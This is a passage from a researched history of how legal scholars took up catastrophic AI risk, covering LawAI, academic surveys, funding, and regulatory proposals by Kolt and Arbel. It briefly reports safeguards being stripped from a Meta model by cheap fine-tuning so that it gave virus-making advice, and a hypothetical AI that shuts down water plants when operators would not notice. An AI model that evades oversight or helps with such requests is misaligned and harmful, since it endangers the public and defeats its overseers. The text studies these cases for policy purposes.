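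The project also changed the kind of work it did. In January 2023, Bliss told a student group, McGill EA x Law, that the project had begun as an academic venture that gave longtermist ideas "a cite-able place", so that universities could offer courses with proper readings. According to the group's record of the talk, he added that the project had recently turned to advocacy and policy advice. It had also hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to plan lawsuits, but this team soon shifted toward advice on legislation and regulation. The lawsuits Bliss described in the talk still concerned biology, such as claims against dangerous laboratories and companies that make DNA to order.

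The project changed its name a year later. It was still publishing under its old web address in November 2023, but by February 2024 it was recruiting fellows as LawAI, according to the list of posts in EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*.

The method's weak point is that its ranking can depend on tractability, which is largely a guess about politics. The method also favours neglected problems, and AI becomes less neglected as more lawyers and governments take it up, so at some point the method ought to favour another problem. A member could reply that AI's importance has grown faster than the number of people working on it, and that may well be right. One participant told Bliss that anybody who proved that AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". The organisation would now find it much harder to welcome such a proof, because it has AI in its name and has hired its staff to work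 only on AI.

### The survey of legal academics

While the project was choosing its causes, Martínez and Winter asked more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world what they thought of the underlying idea. They also surveyed more than 1,000 American adults separately. They describe both surveys in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), a post on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog.

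In the first pair of questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people in the near and far future, animals, the environment and AI systems. Martínez and Winter defined welfare broadly, as "rights, interests, and/or well-being". In both surveys, the protection respondents wanted for people in the far future was about two and a half to three times as high as the protection they thought such people have, and roughly equal to what they thought living people have. The gap between actual and desired protection was wider for people in the far future than for any other group.

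Martínez and Winter also asked the academics whether there are feasible, predictable ways for law to influence the future. For the period at least 100 years from now, 74.5 percent agreed that there are. For the period at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9 percent agreed, still more than disagreed. Answers were similar for particular fields, such as constitutional and criminal law, and for particular dangers, including AI. The Environmental Law Institute, in discussing what the results mean for climate change, notes that the survey also covered which groups could have standing, the right to bring a case in court.

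Martínez and Winter concluded from these answers that legal longtermism, the view that law ought to protect the far future, is "a democratic mandate". The questions do not support nearly so strong a claim. Respondents could give every group a high score without having to choose between them. Somebody who wants the law to protect people in the year 2500 may still refuse to pay higher taxes for it, or to delay a useful technology. Martínez and Winter themselves write that people accept the principles "at least on an abstract level", but elected officials have to decide on specific budgets and bills.

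The authors also had an interest in the result. They had founded an organisation to promote the protection of future generations, and it published the survey in its own working paper series. The questions closely match the project's three criteria: whether future people matter, whether the law neglects them, and whether the law can help them. Favourable answers to all three make a case for the project's existence. This does not suggest that the numbers are false, but it is a reason to examine the wording closely, to give little weight to the interpretation, and to want researchers with no stake in the result to repeat the survey. Academics who already cared about the subject may also have been more willing to answer, which would raise the scores.

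Even with those caveats, the survey is evidence against the common assumption that most legal academics think it absurd for law to concern itself with the next century. Existing law gave them reasons to think otherwise. About a third of the world's constitutions mention future generations, mostly in connection with the environment or natural resources, according to research by two of the project's authors. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law, citing a special duty of care toward future generations. But a scholar can approve of that judgment without believing that AI might kill everyone, and the survey does not show how many of the 500 believed it.

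### Donors and the collapse of FTX

The project depended on donations from effective altruists. By its launch, it had raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of Effective Giving, which helps wealthy people decide where to donate. The EA Forum also connects the project with 2021 grant rounds at two funds that support work on existential risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, but lists no amounts.

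The movement had a great deal of money by then, and much of it depended on a few fortunes. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of another cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had been worth as much as $29 billion and had pledged much of it to reducing existential risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, prosecutors charged him with fraud the next month, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Bliss writes that funding in the field fell steeply, though he thought donors' total commitments probably still exceeded $10 billion. He does not say whether any of Bankman-Fried's money had reached the Legal Priorities Project.

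The scandal also damaged the case for taking existential risk seriously, which journalists and academics ridiculed as a fantasy of technology billionaires or as public relations for a fraudster. Bliss calls such reactions shallow and deeply inaccurate, and he is right that a donor's crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But donors do have some influence over which questions get studied. A handful who shared one philosophy could pay lawyers to work on human extinction when few law schools had any reason to, and without them the subject might have gone unstudied for years. Both the danger and the money seem to have drawn scholars to it, since the founders had formed their views before they raised the funds, and the funds then allowed them to hire people who agreed.

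### Clients who are not yet born

The project's stated purpose in 2020 was to protect future generations. Clients normally decide what their lawyer should try to achieve, and can complain about the lawyer or find a new one. People who do not yet exist can do none of this and, as one advocate told Bliss, "don't get to chime in". Lawyers for other causes face this difficulty only in part.

Critics have made a similar objection about lawyers whose clients were alive. Derrick Bell, a law professor and former civil rights lawyer, argued in the 1970s that civil rights lawyers pursued racial integration in schools when many black parents cared more about the quality of the teaching. A lawyer who claims to speak for the people of the year 2500 risks presenting personal opinions as theirs, and those people, unlike the parents, cannot object. The risk looks serious because moral views have changed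 enormously over the centuries. A pseudonymous reader of the Verfassungsblog post gave attitudes to homosexual relationships as a recent example.

In reply, some advocates told Bliss that they did not "represent" future people, because representation implies a duty to follow a client's wishes and future people have no wishes to follow. Others said that they answered to their own moral reasoning and to the discipline of their method, which one called "internal accountability". The most common reply was that a lawyer needs to know very little about future people to serve them. They argued that future people will surely want to survive, have their basic needs met and make their own choices, so people today should avoid extinction and other irreversible outcomes.

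This reply works well when the risk is extinction, which would leave no one with any choices to make. It is less helpful once the advocates must choose a policy. Suppose a strict licensing law would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe but delay a medical technology by ten years. Future people's interest in existing does not settle whether that trade is worthwhile, or whether a liability rule would be better. The lawyers are following their own judgment on such questions. Internal accountability is also accountability only in a loose sense, since no outsider can enforce it. A judge can at least supervise and replace a guardian appointed by a court to protect unborn heirs in a trust dispute.

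Most of those Bliss interviewed also felt answerable to people alive today, who would die in any such catastrophe and who bear the burden of preventing it. A few held their own work to that standard, pointing out that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could instead have saved a child from a preventable disease, so the event had better be worth it. One participant, by contrast, thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of present humans, because people are so bad at thinking about unlikely disasters. People may be bad at this, but the view is alarming as a principle for lawyers because it would permit them to disregard anyone who disagreed.

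Lawsuits also posed a more practical conflict, because they need a living plaintiff, whose interests may differ from the lawyers'. A family suing a laboratory after an accident may want a quick settlement, while the lawyers want a judgment that changes the whole industry. The project knew of this danger from the history of civil rights cases. In an internal report, it said it wanted to avoid mistreating plaintiffs in the same way.

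The advocates also worried about who was making these judgments. The movement had started with a conversation at Oxford among mostly white men, but the project was more international. Between them, the roughly twelve people at its team meetings had nationalities and legal training from Africa, Australia, Europe and the Americas. A Kenyan member taught an eleven-week programme for around sixty law students in Nairobi. Some of those students at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous", given the poverty and corruption around them. In their teacher's own survey at the end of the course, they rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern, though such a survey is poor evidence of lasting conviction.

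### LawAI in 2025

By 2025 the organisation's stated mission was to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI", whereas in 2020 it had spoken of future generations. The founders may have changed their minds about the purpose or only about how to express it. Bliss found that advocates already spoke differently to officials, and one told him that "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Some of the older thinking is still visible in LawAI's promise to emphasise "radical optionality" in 2026, meaning policies that keep a government's choices open while nobody knows how AI will develop. This resembles what the advocates had told Bliss future people would want.

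LawAI reports that its staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expected to add another 50 percent in 2026. It spent $5.1 million, about 71 percent of it on staff. The money came from foundations and individual donors. The annual report does not name them, whereas the 2020 announcement had named Delo as a funder. LawAI says that relying on gifts protects it from commercial and political influence, but without the donors' names, readers cannot judge how independent it is of them.

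Applications for LawAI's research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, though the figures are not quite comparable because LawAI added a winter fellowship to the summer one. In the same report, LawAI says it received 4,971 applications for the summer fellowship alone, 6.8 times the previous year's total. That would mean about 730 applications in 2024, more than the 638 it reports for the whole year. The growth was very large on either count, and it shows that many law students and young lawyers wanted a paid start in a fashionable field, and perhaps that some of them feared a catastrophe.

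LawAI's staff now work in three teams. One deals with American law, including what federal agencies can already do about AI. Another deals with the European Union, where Winter advised officials on a code of practice. The third, Legal Frontiers, develops longer-term ideas such as law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means. Former fellows and researchers have gone to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. Two former research scholars joined that office in 2025, and two more had accepted jobs there.

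LawAI has also formed ties with law faculties, from which its founders were once rather distant. Its fellows and affiliates include the law professors Weil, Arbel, Peter Salib, Alan Rozenshtein and Noam Kolt, who all write about advanced AI. They disagree with one another about the remedy. But they share a connection to LawAI, so the fact that several of them treat AI as a possible cause of catastrophe is weaker evidence of independent agreement than the number of names and universities would suggest.

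## 2023 and early 2024: law professors take up AI safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached a hundred million users within two months, according to Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computer science's highest award, signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the award, left Google at the beginning of May to speak openly about the dangers of AI. On 16 May senators held a hearing on how to regulate AI, and before the end of the month Bengio and Hinton had signed the statement on extinction that Bliss later cited. President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October. In about a year, according to *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*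 by Arbel and colleagues, the subject had moved from internet subcommunities to the nightly news and the dinner table.

Some of the legal scholars who wrote about AI catastrophe in this period had worked with language models before most of the public had heard of them. In 2022, Noam Kolt and Yonathan Arbel each published an article on how such models could help consumers understand contracts. Both came to AI safety from contract law, although Kolt, then a doctoral candidate in Toronto, was also a research affiliate of LawAI.

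Many other lawyers interested in the new chatbots had different concerns. The organisers of a July 2023 workshop on generative AI and law chose intellectual property and privacy as its main legal topics, according to GenLaw's *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. About forty people joined the workshop's round tables, roughly twice as many as attended the first meeting on law and AI safety a few weeks later.

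### Kolt's case for preparing for "black swans"

Kolt starts from harms that scholars of bias and privacy already recognised. Software that predicted reoffending was biased against black defendants, and automated trading set off a trillion-dollar stock market crash in 2010. He describes these as failures of alignment and argues that similar failures will do more damage as people give more important work to more capable systems. His example is a system that controls the power supply of water treatment plants and has the goal of saving energy. It might cut off the plants' electricity because nobody specified that the water must keep flowing. Even with a better goal, it might learn to shut down plants when the operators would not notice. Kolt could present his subject as an extension of existing scholarship by treating bias and catastrophe as one problem at different scales. He took drafts to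 the 2023 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, one of the meetings that had helped to make privacy and bias the main topics.

Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, a writer on financial risk, who uses it for an unexpected event that has an extreme impact and that people find easy to explain afterwards. His examples include the 2008 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic. He expects AI to produce such events because its abilities have arrived unexpectedly. One model went from complete failure on logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy merely because its developers trained it for longer.

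The term "black swan" does not fit all of Kolt's argument. Specialists had already warned about most of the dangers he lists, including cyberattacks, chemical weapons and failing infrastructure, and Taleb objected to calling the pandemic a black swan. Acting on existing warnings can address a known but neglected danger, while preparing for an unknown one requires general readiness. Kolt moves between the two. He also counts political polarisation and the manipulation of public opinion among the large-scale harms, so his category is wider than catastrophic risk.

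Kolt does not expect companies to prevent these harms unless the law requires it, partly because of the culture of the field. By one estimate he cites, only about 2 percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. From 2020 that conference required authors to discuss their work's effects on society, but an interview study concluded that the requirement mostly changed what researchers wrote in their papers. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that delays a model, or adds a safeguard that makes it less useful, may lose business to a less careful rival.

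Much of the harm also falls on people who are not the company's customers. Kolt gives the example of a software firm that builds an app using a program that writes code, and criminals exploit a security flaw in that code. The app's users never dealt with the program's maker. They may be unable to prove that the flaw was the maker's fault, since the software firm should have checked the code, and each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. If the flaw is in very widely used software, the total loss may exceed what the maker or any insurer could pay. Software firms can't easily demand a safer program either, because they often can't judge how secure its code is, and the maker may not know how to improve it.

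This is the standard economic argument about pollution, and it does not depend on any forecast about AI. It leaves out some opposing incentives, since a company that causes a visible disaster loses customers and attracts regulators. But those incentives are weak when the harm is hard to trace, as in the example.

### Five principles of "algorithmic preparedness"

Kolt found that the laws under discussion in 2023 mostly overlooked such risks. The European Union's draft AI Act followed the model of product safety law, which protects individual consumers, and Canada's draft defined harm only as harm to an individual. (The final European act, adopted in 2024, added duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.) Kolt offered five principles rather than a complete regulatory scheme.

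The first, "anticipation", is that governments should try to identify and reduce large-scale harm in advance. If attackers used a weakness in aviation software to kill as many people as died on 9/11, no payment afterward could make up for it. Anticipation is hard because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody can tell what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, society depends on the technology too much to control it easily. Kolt suggests that officials could get better information by testing advanced systems themselves, requiring companies to report the results of their own tests, and protecting or even paying employees who reveal dangers.

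"Diversification" means using several safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, as an investor holds different kinds of assets. Chip makers and cloud companies could vet their customers, a tax could push developers to spend more on safety, and developers could limit what users may do with their most capable models. Kolt wants several regulators too. He favours a scheme in which the government sets safety goals and private auditing firms compete to check whether AI companies meet them. Because auditors who depend on the companies for business would have a reason to be lenient, the government would also have to check the auditors.

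A rule has "scalability" if it still works when there are many more AI systems doing more complicated tasks. Kolt doubts that requirements for human oversight meet this test, because people are too slow and too expensive to supervise many fast systems. He would rather fund automated auditing methods, which would use AI to regulate AI.

Under "experimentation", officials would keep trying new rules and measuring the results. Kolt imagines a scheme that pays people for finding dangerous flaws in AI systems. Officials would randomly assign participants to different rewards to see which worked best, then plant flaws to see whether anybody found them. This would show how well the scheme finds flaws, but no trial can show which rule prevents a disaster that has never happened. Kolt cites another scholar's warning that randomised experiments on catastrophic risks may be neither feasible nor ethical.

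Finally, "recalibrating risk" means that officials who compare the costs and benefits of a rule should give more weight to the worst outcomes. Kolt does not accept the strict precautionary principle, which puts safety above everything else. Holding back a technology has drawbacks too, and heavy restrictions on AI could slow research into making it safer.

### Regulating the technology as well as its uses

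Arbel and colleagues, three law professors at Alabama, Utah and the University of California, Davis, make a more definite proposal that developers should need official approval before they build and release AI systems. They open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers told a language model from Meta that they wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, and the model refused to help. They then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. The professors acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But other people could cheaply remove the protections from a model on which Meta had spent an estimated $5 million.

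By "systemic" regulation they mean rules for the technology itself, from design and training to release, in addition to rules for particular uses such as hiring or lending. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, a representative of IBM had urged Congress to regulate only the uses. The professors call this approach "myopic" and give four reasons for going further:

- Some risks exist wherever anyone uses the technology. A system that can infer private facts from ordinary data threatens privacy whoever owns it.
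- Separate laws for each risk would be slow and costly to pass, and would leave gaps.
- Once a general-purpose model is public, nobody can police everything people do with it. Users downloaded one popular model, BERT, 38 million times in February 2024 alone.
- New risks will emerge that legislators did not foresee, and a law about known uses would miss them.

The argument about public models is the most persuasive, since control before release may be the only control that works. The argument from efficiency is weaker. A licensing agency would still need separate tests for privacy, bias and help with weapons, so it would take on much of the work of writing separate laws. Some harms also depend heavily on how a model is used. A model that uses commuting distance to predict who will quit doesn't affect job applicants until an employer uses it in hiring.

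Arbel and his co-authors do not consider a large-scale AI disaster likely, and they think an existential one even less likely. They base their case for caution on uncertainty. When nobody can assign reliable probabilities and one possible outcome is catastrophic, they favour the "maximin" rule, under which officials choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Kolt discusses the same rule, and both articles take it from Cass Sunstein, who thinks it suits only special circumstances.

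The professors also address the objection that caution could deprive humanity of enormous benefits. They reply that many of the expected benefits come with harms, such as economic growth that puts people out of work. They add that people would keep innovating without extremely capable AI, and that a later generation could still decide to speed up AI development, but nobody can reverse extinction. Governments could relax the rules if an asteroid or a pandemic threatened everyone. A critic might answer that, after years of restriction, AI would not be ready in time. The professors consider this but say it can't justify having no regulation at all.

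The maximin rule supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Regulation might make extinction less likely but could not rule it out, so the worst case is the same with or without regulation. Taken literally, the rule therefore gives no reason to prefer either. The real argument for regulation is that it would reduce the chance of disaster at an acceptable cost, which is a judgement about probabilities, however rough. Kolt's principle of giving extra weight to the worst outcomes avoids this problem.

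The article ends with seven principles for American law:

1. Regulate AI as a technology, and not only through its uses.
2. Review systems before developers build and release them, for instance by requiring licences. As a warning, the professors cite a training run at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the goal. The model learned to write what people rated worst, while the researchers slept.
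3. Make domestic rules compatible with international ones, but do not wait for other countries.
4. Fund research on alignment, and consider requiring companies to invest in it as well.
5. Use several kinds of regulation, so that the failure of one does not lead to catastrophe.
6. At a minimum, address the most obvious routes to harm. The professors name voice cloning, systems that improve themselves, highly autonomous systems and the open release of large models.
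7. Let the states legislate as well as Congress, since they can try different approaches.

They also want courts to play a part, because a lawsuit can draw attention to a dangerous system sooner than lobbying can. But they warn that court files could reveal how to build one. They suggest international oversight through registries of AI developers, which could be confidential. Their model for handling such secrets is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which examines sensitive information without publishing it.

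The proposal covers discrimination and fraud as well as catastrophe, which makes it much broader than its most alarming examples require. The breadth is partly political. Critics of the new field were already demanding that regulators choose between addressing present and future harms. The professors reject this as a "false choice" and hope that people worried about either will support the same law.

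### A workshop, a centre and a failed grant application

In August 2023 more than twenty legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had published the statement on extinction. According to the research agenda that Arbel and colleagues published afterwards, the participants agreed that AI would have significant effects across society, that it could cause large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", and that lawyers had a distinctive role in reducing the danger. Their agreement is unsurprising, since an AI safety organisation hosted the meeting. The point about lawyers gave law professors without technical training a reason to join in.

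By March 2024 legal scholars had a new organisation, the Center for Law & AI Risk, where they could discuss drafts and exchange ideas. The Center for AI Safety also offered computing power to those whose research needed it.

Three of the professors involved, Arbel, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier, had meanwhile tried to raise money for a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review. They applied through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. The journal would invite papers, and the grant would pay for the chosen authors' flights and hotels. If no leading journal was interested, the professors could use the money to promote AI safety in law another way, such as a prize competition. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, supported the application because he thought a symposium would greatly increase the subject's prestige among legal academics. Manifund could not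 fund it because a rush of year-end grants had used up the budget.

Because student editors rely on reputation, a symposium at a leading journal would have made later articles on the subject easier to place. It would also have produced articles that were written partly because of a grant. Academics in many fields organise conferences this way, and the articles might have been excellent, but readers could not have taken their number as a sign of spontaneous interest.

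Frazier also prepared a course that other professors could copy, with encouragement from the Legal Priorities Project. Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* lays out sixteen weeks of classes, starting with the potentially catastrophic consequences of AI. Students write a memo to a particular official proposing a way to reduce some risk from AI, then pitch the idea in ten minutes. Frazier says the course is meant to produce more scholarship and to interest more young professionals in AI safety. The main assignment requires students to identify a risk and a remedy, which leaves little room for a student who concludes that the danger is exaggerated. When Frazier published the syllabus, there was not yet a mailing list for professors teaching the course.

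### The research agenda of March 2024

The agenda that came out of the workshop appeared on 11 March 2024 in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. Its eight authors ask 64 numbered questions. Ten are general, and the other 54 fall under eleven headings.

| Heading | Questions | An example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional and administrative law | 9 | Which agencies could best understand the technical issues? |
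| National security and military law | 8 | When is an AI system's action in another country an act of war? |
| International law | 6 | Could treaties slow an AI race between countries? |
| Private law | 6 | Who is liable when an AI system with no human user causes harm? |
| Tax law | 5 | How could taxes keep AI development at a desirable pace? |
| Criminal law and procedure | 4 | Which laws should cover crimes by autonomous AI systems? |
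| Political economy | 4 | How can regulators avoid serving the industry they regulate? |
| Corporate law and financial regulation | 4 | How does limited liability affect the release of dangerous systems? |
| Antitrust law | 3 | Could companies lawfully agree to pause development? |
| Intellectual property law | 3 | How far should trade secret law protect AI laboratories? |
| Environmental law | 2 | Who should be liable for environmental harm that AI causes? |

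No heading covers privacy, civil rights or employment law, the branches that had produced much of the writing on AI before 2019. Some of the questions are old, though. Scherer asked in 2016 how tort law should treat an accident that no human user caused. The antitrust question is newer and shows what lawyers could add to the debate. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so the pause requested in the open letter might have been illegal if the companies had arranged it among themselves.

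The agenda leaves open several questions that *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats as settled, such as how a law should define the AI system it regulates and whether frontier models should need licences at all. Two of that paper's three authors, Arbel and Matthew Tokson, also signed the agenda. Other questions in the agenda are worded in a way that assumes an answer, including whether constitutional limits on Congress will "hamper" good AI safety laws and how lawmakers might "manage" those limits. A scholar of free speech or federalism might consider the same limits a protection against bad laws.

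The agenda's largest claim rests on comparing alignment with the principal-agent problem, which it says makes alignment "intimately familiar to lawyers". Kolt says more cautiously that aspects of it are familiar. The two problems are similar because nobody can describe in advance everything that matters, and constant monitoring of the agent is impractical. A company that measures success only by profit may make its profits in ways that hurt other people, and an AI system that pursues a crude measure of success can also hurt people. Legal scholars and economists have long studied contracts that can't cover every eventuality, and some researchers had applied that work to AI by 2019.

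The comparison helps less in finding a remedy. Employers and courts influence people through things they already want, such as money, a good reputation and staying out of prison. They can also rely on common sense. An employee told to save electricity at a water plant knows without being told that the water must keep flowing. Developers can't assume that an AI system has these wants or common sense. They have to produce both through training, and much of the alignment problem is that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

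The comparison also does not cover deliberate misuse, since a system that helps a terrorist is serving its principal perfectly. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* has a broader version, in which environmental, tax and criminal law all try to align people and companies with the interests of the community. That version covers the terrorist's misuse, but it is too general to give much guidance on designing a machine.

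Lawyers could therefore claim to know the problem better than its solution. The agenda partly concedes this by asking, among its private law questions, what the principal-agent literature can teach about alignment. Other writers later tried to turn the comparison into legal doctrine. Technical researchers seem to have made little use of legal knowledge in the meantime. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) still describes law as a source that work on alignment has generally overlooked.

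### Signs of the field's size

Nobody appears to have published a count of law review articles on catastrophic AI risk by year. Any count would depend heavily on which articles were included, since some, like Kolt's, cover polarisation as well as chemical weapons. Arbel and colleagues say that legal scholars have neglected AI regulation at the level of the technology, and they name only two notable exceptions, Kolt's article and a book chapter by Simon Chesterman. That list undercounts writing on catastrophe because it leaves out McGinnis, Scherer and Margot Kaminski. Kaminski suggested in 2023 that AI might present catastrophic risks, and Arbel and colleagues cite her separately.

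Meetings have grown since the twenty or so people met in San Francisco in 2023. More than forty scholars attended a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 on law-following AI alone, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Both figures include computer scientists and other specialists as well as lawyers. Attendance also depends on money and invitations, and a British government research agency helped to fund the Cambridge meeting.

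The subject has also spread beyond the United States. CUHK Law's *Call for Papers* announces a conference in Hong Kong on legal responses to AI's "existential threat", with a book to follow. The organisers are building on a 2025 article in the Michigan Journal of International Law that argues for an international obligation to regulate AI.

The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* lists a series of papers on AI safety and describes an initiative under Arbel that concentrates on the subject. In September 2025 Arbel and Salib gave a lunchtime talk at Harvard on catastrophic risk, and the announcement, Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), mentioned time for questions about careers. Along with the thousands of applications for LawAI's fellowships, this suggests that student interest may have grown faster than the number of professors working on the subject.

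The same few people account for much of this activity. Arbel co-wrote one of the two main articles and the agenda, applied for the symposium grant, runs the Alabama initiative and spoke at Harvard. Salib and Frazier also worked on both the agenda and the grant application, so adding up articles, meetings and courses would count some scholars several times. Salib and Frazier have also attended Emory Law School's *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence*, a general meeting on AI whose dozens of past participants include specialists in subjects such as copyright and employment discrimination. In early 2024, probably no more than a few dozen legal scholars worked mainly on catastrophic AI risk.

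## From 2023: does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

The scholars who took up catastrophic risk soon had critics in law schools and think tanks. Some thought that talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing to people and helped the companies building AI. Others criticized the legal form that most AI rules were taking, whatever harm the rules addressed. Still others doubted that legislators could write good rules for a danger that had not yet appeared. These critics are unlikely to unite, since some want much more regulation of existing AI systems and others want almost no new law.

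### Limited attention and money

In 2023 Ryan Calo, who had dismissed the "AI apocalypse" six years earlier, wrote an essay for the online magazine Undark in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Calo lists what AI was already doing: making up facts, reproducing bias, helping governments and companies watch people, displacing workers and using ever more energy. Repairing this damage takes staff and money. Calo grants that society could in theory deal with immediate and distant dangers together, but argues that in practice "money and attention are finite", so work on a speculative danger leaves less for people whom AI is hurting now. The statement had called preventing extinction a "priority", which Calo reads as an admission that immediate and distant dangers compete for resources.

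Scarcity alone does not support Calo's conclusion, because if extinction were likely, limited resources would be a reason to move money toward preventing it. The argument also needs the premise that the risk is low. Calo argued in the Undark essay that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every attempt to contain it.

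The same two premises appear in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings. It advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because AI progress seemed to be slowing and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research as well as an ordinary human technician. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so that reason for waiting no longer holds. The commentary did accept that someone must solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a generally intelligent system.

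Kolt replies that lawmakers have a responsibility to address both kinds of harm. That doesn't settle how to divide resources between them, but he adds that considerable resources already go to well-documented harms such as biased software, and far fewer to larger ones such as failing infrastructure. If so, an extra hour or dollar may achieve more when spent on the larger harms. The two agendas also overlap. Kolt expects AI in safety-critical work to make existing inequality worse, and Arbel and colleagues count harms to vulnerable people among the broad risks they want the law to address. A law protecting employees who report dangerous products could help with both kinds of harm, but a law on hiring tests would do nothing about biological weapons, so legislators would still have to decide which bill to take up first.

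In 2023, people on both sides mostly asserted an answer to the empirical question of whether concern about catastrophic risk displaces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. They presented the risks of AI in different ways and measured the effect on people's perceptions. People who had read dramatic warnings remained very concerned about current problems. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

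The researchers probably did not reach this result out of sympathy for people who warn of AI catastrophe. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes announcing the study with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom". But the experiments measured worry, which is not scarce in the way Calo means, since people can worry about several things at once but a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings.

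The evidence about institutions is thinner. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a few months after the statement on extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Donors concerned with present harms did not obviously lose interest. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's current harms. A large and rapid diversion of resources looks unlikely, but nobody can say what these donors and officials would have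 done without the extinction debate, and effects on budgets may take years to show.

By early 2024, work on catastrophic risk is unlikely to have drawn much attention away from present harms in legal scholarship, because too few scholars worked mainly on catastrophe to displace other subjects from the law reviews.

Extinction talk may also not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd anything out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has not led people to take sustained political action. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and were looking for effective messages, so their study is not a neutral test of Calo's claim. If they are right, though, advocates who fear a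 catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms more often.

### Warnings that suit the companies

In the Undark essay, Calo also asks why the people who build AI and profit from it were leading the campaign to warn about it. Calo knows and respects many of the signatories and thinks most of them are sincere. But warning about extinction costs a company far less than correcting bias or compensating displaced workers, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics staff. Calo predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories.

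The warning may even help sell the product, since a technology powerful enough to end humanity sounds like one that a business can't ignore. A government that believes the technology is that powerful may also hesitate to regulate it for fear that China will get ahead. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement and also warned that the company would leave Europe if the EU's rules became too burdensome.

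One reader replied beneath the essay that the signatories might want others to believe in the danger because they believed in it themselves, and that if society declined to develop the technology, it would avoid the present harms too. Neither point shows that the danger is real, but a company can have an interest in a claim that is true.

Companies also had an interest in the opposite claim. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out immediate challenges, which is very close to Calo's argument. Meta also donates to Brookings, which discloses this under its commentary and says that no donation influenced the findings. Anyone who discounts Altman's fears because of his motives would have to discount Clegg's reassurance too.

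Kolt, like Arbel, Tokson and Lin, wanted new legal rules for AI companies, not the workshops and white papers that Calo predicted. Calo was partly right, since there have been plenty of both. But California also passed a binding act in 2025, over objections from some industry groups.

A narrower version of the objection still holds, because large companies can influence a rule even when they would prefer not to have it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to help shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson gives the example of a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. A licensing system for AI could similarly protect the few companies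 that can afford the lawyers and the tests. Legislators can limit this effect by covering only the most expensive models, since a start-up that can't afford to comply usually can't afford to train such a model either.

### What risk regulation leaves out

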